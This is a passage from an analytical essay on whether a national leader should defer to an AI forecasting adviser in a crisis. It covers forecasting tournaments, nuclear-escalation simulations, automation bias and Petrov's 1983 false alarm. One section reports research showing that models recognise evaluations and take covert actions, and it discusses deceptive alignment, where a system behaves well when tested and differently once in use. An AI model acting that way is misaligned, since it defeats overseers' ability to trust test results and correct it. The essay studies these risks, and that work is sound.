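Another option is to test the adviser on past crises, giving it only what governments knew at the time. The main problem is leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the system. Language models have been trained on many books about the October 1973 war, for example, so asking one whether the Egyptian exercises beside the Suez Canal that month will end quietly is a poor test of its judgment. Changing the names may not help, because the details still identify the case. If the system can search the web, it may find pages written after the event. Whoever prepares the file also knows how the crisis ended, and may keep the reports that turned out to matter and drop the misleading ones.

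A retrospective test is good evidence only if the system could not have learned the outcome and the file it is given contains the false leads that officials faced. Crises that began after the system's training ended come closest to meeting these conditions, as do those whose files are still secret, but there are few of either. Good results on past crises are also a guide to the next one only if the next attacker resembles past ones. An adviser that would have detected every surprise attack of the twentieth century might miss one planned by generals who have studied how AI systems interpret satellite images.

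Independent auditors cannot produce more crises, but they can make an adviser's record less misleading in some ways. They can set secret questions, count the forecasts that the developer left out, and confirm that the system in the leader's office is the one that took the tests. They can do this without understanding how the system works. COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used to assess offenders' risk of reoffending, was a trade secret, but researchers still found that it did no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information, as Rost (2026) recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Such a check is possible because courts deal with thousands of offenders. An audit of the adviser would show how well it would judge in a crisis only if the auditors had enough comparable cases and tested it with the same intelligence feeds it would use then. The auditors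 would also have to be independent of the developer, or their agreement might add as little as the follower's.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Each of these methods assumes that the adviser will behave in a crisis as it did when people were scoring it. That assumption is less safe if the system can tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline.

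*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the safety testing organisation Apollo Research, found that AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers made it less aware of this, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

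None of this research tested a forecaster advising a government. A system can't forecast a real event correctly just by noticing that it is in a test, so a good record on live questions does show ability. It is weaker evidence that the adviser will use that ability the same way when a war depends on the answer. Rost describes the possibility of "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during evaluation but pursues different ones once in use.

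More forecasts of the same kind would not remove this worry. Suppose the leader initially thinks the adviser is 49 per cent likely to be reliable, 49 per cent likely to be mediocre, and 2 per cent likely to be a capable system that would mislead the government in a major crisis. Hundreds of accurate forecasts would practically rule out mediocrity. But a reliable adviser and a misleading one would both have made those forecasts, so the probability that the adviser is misleading would rise to about 4 per cent. To lower it, the government needs evidence of another kind, such as inspections of the system's internal workings or tests that the system can't distinguish from the real requests they are mixed with.

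### When the gap in ability is very large

Rost argues that a system's track record would stop being usable if the system were far enough ahead of the people judging it. The service conception does not require people to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to compare its results with what would have happened otherwise. People can do this roughly for central banks, because legislators with staff economists can see whether the bank met its inflation target. Rost thinks the comparison would fail for a superintelligent system with binding powers over some area of government. The system's interventions might change events so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. Better measures would not solve the problem, because people would lack the ability to tell whether a measure captured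 what they cared about.

Rost argues that the usual checks on a superintelligent authority would also all fail at once, because each would depend on somebody being able to assess its performance. By contrast, a central bank that explains its decisions badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its governor.

The argument is partly true by definition, since Rost calls the gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough. That definition doesn't settle how large the gap must be, which varies with the question. A poor chess player who loses every game can tell that the opponent is stronger. Likewise, the leader can count a system's correct forecasts even if nobody understands its reasoning, because seeing whether tanks crossed a border takes no special ability.

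Not knowing what would have happened otherwise is a more serious problem, and it arises even if the adviser is not superintelligent and has no binding powers. Suppose the adviser warns that a neighbour will attack, the leader mobilises, and no attack comes. The warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have deterred the neighbour. If the leader always followed such warnings, the adviser could be wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it. A government could reduce this problem by having the adviser make forecasts about other countries' disputes and keeping them sealed until the outcomes were known, so that the adviser could not affect those outcomes through the leader. But the leader most needs forecasts about the country's own borders, and could not act on those if they stayed sealed.

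## What do experiments show about AI advice and the people who use it?

Raz's condition compares how well a leader does by following the adviser with how well the same leader would do alone. Measuring this directly would require heads of government to make real decisions both with and without the adviser, so researchers have instead studied how well AI systems forecast, what the systems choose in simulated crises, and what people do with AI advice. Good results in one of these areas don't guarantee good results in another. A leader whose adviser is more accurate than they are will still gain nothing if they reject its sound warnings and accept its mistaken ones.

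### AI systems against expert forecasters

Until recently, the best human forecasters clearly outperformed AI bots. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which its strongest human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as bots before anyone knows the outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored 20 points below the Pro team on 93 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 29 to 11 points below. Between January and April 2026, ten Pros faced the leading bots on 99 questions, and the gap shrank to 1.25 points. The interval ran from about 5 points below the Pros to 2 points above, so luck could explain the difference.

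The Pros were still more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots were more accurate, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot. The questions covered business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so the result is only a rough guide to how well the bots would predict an invasion.

A second test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. For the best system, built by the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41. This means a difference in accuracy this large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters, but it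 doesn't show that the system and the superforecasters are equally good. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and seldom revised their answers, although they normally forecast in teams, which consistently do better than individuals. It adds that many of the questions could be answered from sports or climate records. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are fair criticisms of a claim about the best that people can do. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

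On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and calls them less demanding than direct contests.

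Raz's condition, though, only requires the adviser to forecast better than the leader, not better than superforecasters, and few heads of government were chosen for their skill at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, reports that by October 2025 the typical member of the public had fallen to 22nd on ForecastBench, behind many language models. This doesn't show that an AI system would forecast better than a prime minister, who has briefings and private contacts that the public lacks. But it suggests that without some such advantage, the leader at the border should not expect to forecast better than the AI system.

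The AI adviser is also faster. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A leader who must decide about the reserves tonight can't wait a week for a slightly better forecast.

### From tournaments to a crisis

Some of the accuracy that these tests measure may come from market prices. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and some systems see the current market price before they answer. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so it was doing little more than copying them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of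 those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None, including the superforecasters, clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

Copying a good prediction market price is a sensible way to forecast, and a leader who could see one should use it too. But traders can't account for a warning based on secret satellite images, and there may be no public market on the invasion, in which case the adviser would have to work without the crowd's estimate.

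Researchers could test an adviser on past crises instead, but telling a model to ignore what it knows about them does not stop that knowledge from affecting its answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. This is the review's reason for doubting several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, which relied on questions whose answers were already public.

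In a crisis, an adviser must also revise its forecasts as news comes in. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes an earlier study, EvolveCast, in which language models changed their forecasts too little and too inconsistently in response to new evidence. Newer systems may do better. A high average score on questions answered only once would not reveal this weakness, and an adviser that still rated an attack likely hours after the neighbour's tanks had turned back could do great harm.

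The larger difference between tournaments and the border case is that the leader can affect the outcome. The leader needs to know how likely an attack is if the reserves mobilise and how likely it is if they don't. Suppose the adviser's 90 per cent is the chance of an attack if the reserves stay at home. If mobilising would reduce that chance to 40 per cent, the warning is a strong reason to mobilise. If it would alarm the neighbour and raise the chance to 97 per cent, the only reason left to mobilise is that the country would be better prepared.

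Forecasts that depend on a condition like this are harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but expect gradual improvement.

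Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader about cause and effect. Governments tend to mobilise when they expect an attack, so attacks may follow mobilisation more often than inaction, even if mobilising prevents some of them. A system that had learned only this pattern would advise against mobilising for the wrong reason. The institute's researchers are studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. A government can't do that with a border crisis, so the adviser's skill at judging cause and effect remains largely unmeasured.

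### What AI systems choose in simulated crises

A leader may want a recommendation as well as a forecast. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how the models handle a leader's choices.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run simulated countries without human help. All the models escalated at times, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated least, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 most. Developers have since replaced all four, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

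In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers showing which were more extreme.

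The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes wars caused by accident. Payne included random accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and these caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once.

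The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any of them. When they backed down, they reduced the level of violence without offering the other side anything. An adviser with this tendency might overlook a small concession that would end the crisis, such as pulling back one unit in the border case in return for a withdrawal.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline than in games without one. Its typical peak on a scale that ran to 1,000 was 900 rather than 175, and it won 75 per cent of games rather than none. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a leader who had tested an adviser only in exercises without a deadline would have learned little about how it might behave under one.

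The simulation also shows how a generally good forecaster can fail. The models usually predicted each other's moves fairly well, partly from past behaviour. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its written reasoning just before a drastic nuclear escalation ended the game. A human leader who has watched several exercises end quietly could make the same mistake, and an opponent that intends to attack has good reason to create such a record first.

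Payne's results don't show that these models would give a leader worse advice than people would. The models played leaders rather than advising them, and no humans played for comparison. Escalation often won the game, but a real leader who used nuclear weapons to gain territory would hardly count the result as a success. Each model also played only 12 games against its rivals and one against itself, so a few unusual games could change the percentages a lot.

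Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, gave both language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by how the scenario was described, and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. This is closer to the comparison that Raz's condition requires. But nobody knows which choices would have worked out best, so the experts' greater caution can't be counted as correct.

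The same is true of *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which measures models' diplomatic preferences, such as how readily they recommend force. A strong preference for restraint would be good in an adviser if the neighbour is bluffing, but bad if the neighbour is about to attack. A leader can learn from such a benchmark which way an adviser leans, but not whether it decides better than the leader does.

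A leader could reasonably use the same system differently for the two tasks. Its record on live questions may justify accepting its estimate that an attack is coming, but the simulations are a reason to ask human advisers how to respond.

### Does a person with AI advice do better?

Experiments show that when an AI system is more accurate than a person, the person often remains less accurate than the system even when using it.

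AI advice seems to help people who would otherwise forecast alone. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate, a large gain from a model that is now several generations old. But the figure comes from comparing people with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show whether people would have done even better by copying a good AI forecast.

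*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. Combining the two tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and covered many kinds of task, most of them far removed from government. They give reason to doubt that a leader will automatically improve on a better adviser, though they don't show how large the loss would be in a crisis.

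The running example shows how such a result can arise. If their mistakes are unrelated, the adviser and the leader are both right on 63 questions in 100, only the adviser is right on 27, and only the leader on seven. Let a be the share of the 27 on which the leader accepts the adviser's correct answer, and b the share of the seven on which the leader accepts its mistake. The number of questions the leader finally gets right is

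63 + 27a + 7(1 − b).

A leader who accepts 17 of the 27 correct answers and two of the seven mistakes scores 85. This leader has gained a great deal from the adviser and caught most of these mistakes, but would have scored 90 by following it every time. To beat the adviser, the leader must reject more mistakes than correct answers, which is difficult when the correct answers are almost four times as common among the disagreements. A leader who accepted 25 of the 27 and only one of the seven would score 94.

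A fixed rule could remove this choice from the leader. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests one on several kinds of data, including 1,055 geopolitical forecasts that 111 people made on 52 questions. Under this rule, a person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. With the figures above, and a minister as reliable as the leader to break ties, the rule would give about 87 correct answers in 100. A majority vote among three such people would give only 78. The rule is therefore much better than leaving the AI out, but slightly worse than following the adviser, because the minister is less reliable than the AI.

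A government might accept that small loss to keep people involved, but it would need a reason other than accuracy on the question at hand.

### Relying on the adviser in the right cases

A leader can rely on an AI adviser too much or too little. The first tendency, called automation bias, includes acting on a mistaken recommendation and failing to act because the system gave no alert. The second, called algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject automated advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the advice is more reliable. In the formula above, automation bias makes b too high and algorithm aversion makes a too low.

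Trusting a machine too little can kill people, and so can trusting it too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The more familiar worry is that officers will approve whatever a targeting system proposes. Only instructing people to be more sceptical of machines would make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely.

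In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an experiment that can detect both errors. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, the researchers could tell who switched and whether they were right to. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

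If the same holds for politicians, a short introduction to AI might make a leader's judgement worse before further experience improved it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a single survey can't show how a person changes as they learn.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later ran the same experiment with people closer to military command. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, completed it. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to error in using the advice, and their trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely. The researchers think military education and training with AI may be responsible.

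That explanation is plausible, since cadets have a practical reason to learn when to trust a machine. The study can't confirm it, because the academy also selects its students, and the army attracts particular kinds of people. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 per cent took the survey, which lasted a median of 12 minutes and earned them a tiny amount of course credit. Those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject. Cadets also differ from heads of government, who are usually much older, rarely have such training, and are used to other people deferring to them.

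Someone doing this task has some evidence of their own to check the advice against, because they can look at a picture of the possible target, but the leader at the border can't see whether the neighbour will attack tomorrow. This difference matters because a leader with less evidence may either cling to a long-held opinion or accept the warning because nothing obvious contradicts it.

An adviser's success can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is unsurprising, because checking a system that is nearly always right seems like a waste of time. Skipping the checks may even be reasonable for minor decisions. But a leader who has stopped checking after 200 correct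 warnings will find it hard to notice a mistaken one that could start a war.

How persuasively an adviser argues may matter as well as how often it has been right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experts were doing the persuading, so the study doesn't show how easily an AI system could persuade an expert, let alone a prime minister with other advisers. It does show that an AI system can be very persuasive even when the listener has no evidence that it is right.

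A persuasive adviser gets more of both its correct answers and its mistakes accepted. Suppose a leader who is right 70 per cent of the time without advice is always persuaded by the adviser. The leader's accuracy will rise to 90 per cent if the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, but fall to 60 per cent if the adviser argues just as well and is right only 60 per cent of the time. The leader may feel equally well advised in both cases.

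## When should a leader who normally defers override the advice?

Raz thought people could follow an authority nearly all the time and still refuse when it was clearly mistaken. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argued that they could spot clear mistakes without weighing the reasons behind every directive, which is the work that deferring is supposed to save. A clear mistake need not be a great one. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal part, and gets a whole number. Anyone can see that the answer is wrong without redoing the sum, even if it is off by less than one, whereas an error of several thousand may go unnoticed unless someone adds the numbers again. A rule that allows exceptions only for clear mistakes therefore takes little effort to apply.

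English appeal courts follow a similar rule. A trial judge has seen the witnesses and may have spent weeks on the case, so an appeal court overturns the judge's findings of fact only if they are "plainly wrong". In *Plainly Wrong*, Perry imagines a judge who finds that someone accepted a contract on Monday 31 March 1987. Any calendar shows that the day was a Tuesday. A leader who knows nothing about armies could spot the same sort of error in a warning of invasion that relied on a call-up order dated next week. The error would be a reason to send the warning back, but it wouldn't prove that no attack is coming, just as the judge's wrong date doesn't prove that there was no contract.

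Real appeals are seldom so simple. In 1985 a ship called the *Ikarian Reefer* ran aground off Sierra Leone, and the insurers refused to pay because they thought the crew had done it deliberately. The trial judge believed the captain, who said he had thought the first impacts were floating logs. The Court of Appeal reviewed the ship's positions and changes of course and concluded that so experienced a captain must have known he was near the shoals, and that he had scuttled the ship. In another of Perry's cases, about the boundary between two properties, the appeal court overturned the judge's finding while admitting that the question was "not easy to determine". Both courts had in effect re-examined the whole question. A leader free to do the same could spend an evening reading the file and then call almost any unwelcome warning plainly wrong.

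Perry proposes a stricter test. If an appeal court believes that the trial judge is the better fact finder, but also that the judge got a particular fact wrong, it should give up whichever belief it is less sure of. Similarly, if the leader is 92 per cent sure that the adviser has better judgment, the leader should reject the warning only when more than 92 per cent sure that it is false. This is a useful check on leaders who are merely doubtful. But Perry designed the test for courts, where the trial judge normally has all the evidence that the appeal court has, and more, whereas the leader may know something that the adviser doesn't.

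The test also determines only what a leader should believe. A leader who rejects the forecast may still have to mobilise if being caught unprepared would be bad enough.

### When the hidden mistake could start a war

Raz's rule does not correct large mistakes that are hard to detect. That may be acceptable for a tax office, whose errors are mostly small and reversible. It is harder to accept when one mistaken warning could lead a country to mobilise and so provoke the war it feared.

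A leader who can't tell which warnings are mistaken will mostly reject correct ones, so overriding more often would not solve this problem. High stakes are a better reason to check the advice than to override it, just as an engineer rechecks the load calculation for a bridge but not a restaurant bill. The leader can have analysts look at the original images, or ask the adviser to redo its assessment without its most important piece of evidence.

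Checking takes time, though, and the reserves stay at home until it is done. Suppose that 90 of every 100 warnings are correct, and that a six-hour check exposes half of the false ones and never rejects a correct one. Checking all 100 would prevent five needless mobilisations and delay 90 necessary ones. Checking could still be worthwhile if needless mobilisations often start wars and six hours make little difference to the defence, but it would be disastrous if the neighbour's tanks could reach the capital in five hours.

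A leader may be able to avoid this choice by using the six hours for steps that are easy to reverse, such as recalling pilots from leave or fuelling vehicles inside their bases. Reassuring forecasts need checking too, because the adviser's serious hidden mistake might be to predict that the exercise will end quietly, and nobody is likely to question a forecast that requires no action.

### Four reasons to stop deferring

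Lange says that someone who normally defers to an AI system should withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the system's tested domain, the system shows signs of systematic error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably did not consider. Otherwise, the user should defer.

The first condition may apply throughout the crisis at the border, because the government has tested the adviser mainly on events smaller than invasions. Lange accepts that few current AI systems would easily qualify for deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to notice when something is wrong. But a leader who doesn't defer still has reason to take the warning into account. If an attack and a quiet ending start out equally likely, and the leader thinks the adviser is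 right about invasions only 75 per cent of the time, the warning raises the probability of an attack to 75 per cent. If the leader independently disagrees and is right 70 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 56 per cent.

Suppose instead that the adviser warned of an attack before each of the neighbour's last three exercises, and all three ended quietly. If it gives a false alarm one time in ten, and its mistakes are unrelated, three exercises in a row should all produce false alarms only once in 1,000 times. The leader should suspect that it misreads this neighbour in particular, even if its overall record is good. But if the country mobilised each time, the quiet endings are much weaker evidence of error, because the mobilisations may have deterred the attacks.

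The leader's own opinion can become decisive when an equally reliable source disagrees with the adviser. If a second adviser, also right 90 per cent of the time, expects no attack and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the two forecasts cancel out and an attack is as likely as not. The leader's doubts then lower the probability to 30 per cent. Lange's condition does not include less reliable sources, but several independent ministers who disagree with the adviser can have the same effect.

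The foreign minister's private call is the clearest case of evidence the adviser lacks, and Lange too would let the leader give it to the system and ask for a new assessment. Some evidence is more decisive because the leader has a better way of getting it, like the layperson who looked up and saw no comet. For example, the adviser's forecast of an attack might depend on its prediction that the leader will close a border crossing tomorrow. The leader knows there is no such plan and can also keep the crossing open.

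Lange's list does not include a strong feeling that the adviser is wrong. Such a feeling can mislead even a leader who has dealt with the neighbour for years, just as most people guess wrong about the rope around the equator. But Grundmann allows people to give their own reasons some weight when they have only weak evidence of someone's expertise, so the feeling may count for more if the leader's only evidence of the adviser's record is what the developer says.

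These conditions are reasons for a leader to reconsider the advice, but they don't determine how strong the contrary evidence must be to override it. In almost any crisis, a leader could find a gap in the testing or a fact the adviser had missed. If that were enough to reject the advice, the leader would rarely defer when the stakes were high.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl considered how strong such evidence should be in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would set the formula aside.

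The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its makers had no reason to include them. The exception is justified because the doctor can hardly be mistaken about the leg, and a man who has just broken his leg almost never goes to the cinema that night, so nobody has to weigh the fracture against his love of films. Meehl later wrote that people should use their heads instead of the formula when a case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

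This standard is demanding. To reduce the probability of an attack from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, the leader needs evidence that is nine times as likely if no attack is coming as if one is. Reducing it from 90 per cent to 10 per cent takes evidence that is 81 times as likely. The foreign minister's call is only twice as likely, on the earlier assumption that governments about to attack make such offers half as often as others do. It could matter if the decision was already close, but it is much weaker evidence than a broken leg. If the leader's ambassador saw soldiers arresting the neighbour's president and senior generals an hour ago, that might come closer, although whoever had seized power might still want the war.

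### Do people override in the right cases?

People tend to see more exceptions to a formula than there are. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research in which clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and depart from it. The clinicians found too many exceptions, and their changes made predictions worse more often than better.

Later evidence from outside the laboratory is similar, but some people override advice much better than others. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decided whether to release defendants on bail and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm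 lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

A head of government might belong to the 10 per cent, but would have trouble finding out. Researchers could compare the judges because each had decided many cases, whereas a leader might override a warning of war only once in a career.

The size of a change may also matter. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, apparently because the staff were too optimistic. A planner who makes a large change probably knows something definite, such as that a big customer has cancelled an order, while one who makes a small change may only be tinkering.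 This fits Meehl's advice and counts against a leader regularly taking a few points off the adviser's forecasts because they seem rather high.

People can sometimes catch a system's mistakes without knowing that it has a fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated score of the risk to the child. For a time, a fault made some of these scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff had heard the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with. A leader can catch errors in this way only if they see more than the adviser's conclusion.

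Permission to override may also make a leader more willing to consult the adviser. In experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The country could therefore be better off allowing overrides even if they did slight harm, because a leader with no right to overrule the adviser might stop consulting it.

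### Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous override of a military warning system happened just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

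Petrov later gave several reasons. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, though this meant little at first, because missiles from America would not yet have risen above the radar's horizon.

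Petrov's best reason meets Lange's fourth condition. The satellites detected what looked like the heat of rocket engines, but the system did not assess whether an attack of that size made sense. Even Grundmann could approve of Petrov using his knowledge of what governments try to achieve in a war, because that is a separate subject from what a launch looks like from space. Petrov's doubts about the new system meet the second condition less clearly, because he had general reasons to distrust it but no record of similar errors. The lack of radar detections would have met the third condition only after enough time had passed for the radar to detect any missiles.

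Petrov had weaker grounds for overriding than in the broken-leg case, since he later said that he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. His decision could still have been right at those odds. If he called a real attack a false alarm, Soviet leaders would lose some minutes of warning but could still retaliate with submarines and other forces. If he confirmed a false alarm, they might start a nuclear war.

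One success is weak evidence that Petrov was good at this kind of judgement, or that people in general are. Suppose we think an officer is equally likely to be right about such alarms 90 per cent of the time or only half the time. After seeing him make one correct decision, we should be only 64 per cent sure that he is right 90 per cent of the time. We also remember Petrov because he was right. Five years later, the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a correct system and shot down an airliner, killing everyone on board.

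The case also doesn't prove that Petrov alone prevented a war, because other officers and the country's leaders stood between his report and any launch, and they might have had the same doubts. He was also overruling a new detector that had not yet earned much trust, so the case is a poor guide to overruling an adviser with a long and excellent record.

His reasoning would have failed if the Americans had known about it. Knowing that Soviet officers would dismiss any attack with only five missiles, they could have started with five, aimed at the people who would order retaliation.

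### An adversary who knows the rule

Unlike the weather, a hostile neighbour can change its plans once it knows how the leader uses the adviser. If the leader mobilises when, and only when, the system gives a warning, the neighbour needs only to find preparations that the system will mistake for an exercise. This is easier if the system is a commercial product. When Kristersson asked ChatGPT for a second opinion, any foreign ministry could have bought access to the same service and asked it similar questions. The neighbour could describe different troop deployments to the service until one produced a reassuring answer.

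The adviser's past record would then be misleading. Suppose attacks and quiet endings are equally likely, and the adviser is right about 90 per cent of each. After a reassuring forecast, the chance of attack is 10 per cent. If the neighbour learns to hide half of its attacks from the adviser completely, that chance rises to about 38 per cent. The adviser's forecasts about anyone else would be no worse, so its average score might barely change.

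The neighbour could also cause false alarms deliberately. Each one would cost the country money and keep reservists from their jobs, and after several the leader might stop believing the system. Israel went on alert in the spring of 1973 when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. In October, Egypt attacked under cover of an exercise. Human analysts made those judgements, so this danger exists without AI. But many copies of one system may all respond to a trick in the same way, whereas human analysts might disagree.

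These are good reasons to let a leader depart from the adviser, but a leader's judgement can be manipulated too. If the neighbour knows that private assurances count as new evidence, it will offer them before an attack. Once attackers make such calls as often as peaceful governments do, the foreign minister's call is no evidence either way, and the probability of an attack returns to 90 per cent. A leader who already doubts that an attack is coming may be easier to deceive than the system. Discretion also takes time, and an attacker gains from every hour the cabinet spends arguing.

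A government can make itself less predictable without relying on the leader's hunches. It could have a separate team review some of the adviser's reassuring forecasts, chosen at random. Suppose the team detects 70 per cent of hidden preparations, the country then mobilises in time, and a failed attack costs the neighbour three times what a successful surprise would gain it. If q is the share of forecasts that the team reviews, a surprise attack stops being worthwhile for the neighbour when

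0.7q × 3 > 1 − 0.7q,

which means reviewing about 36 per cent of them. But if the team also mistakes 30 per cent of harmless exercises for attacks, it will raise false alarms about 11 per cent of them. Mobilising each time would be too dangerous if mobilisation can itself start a war.

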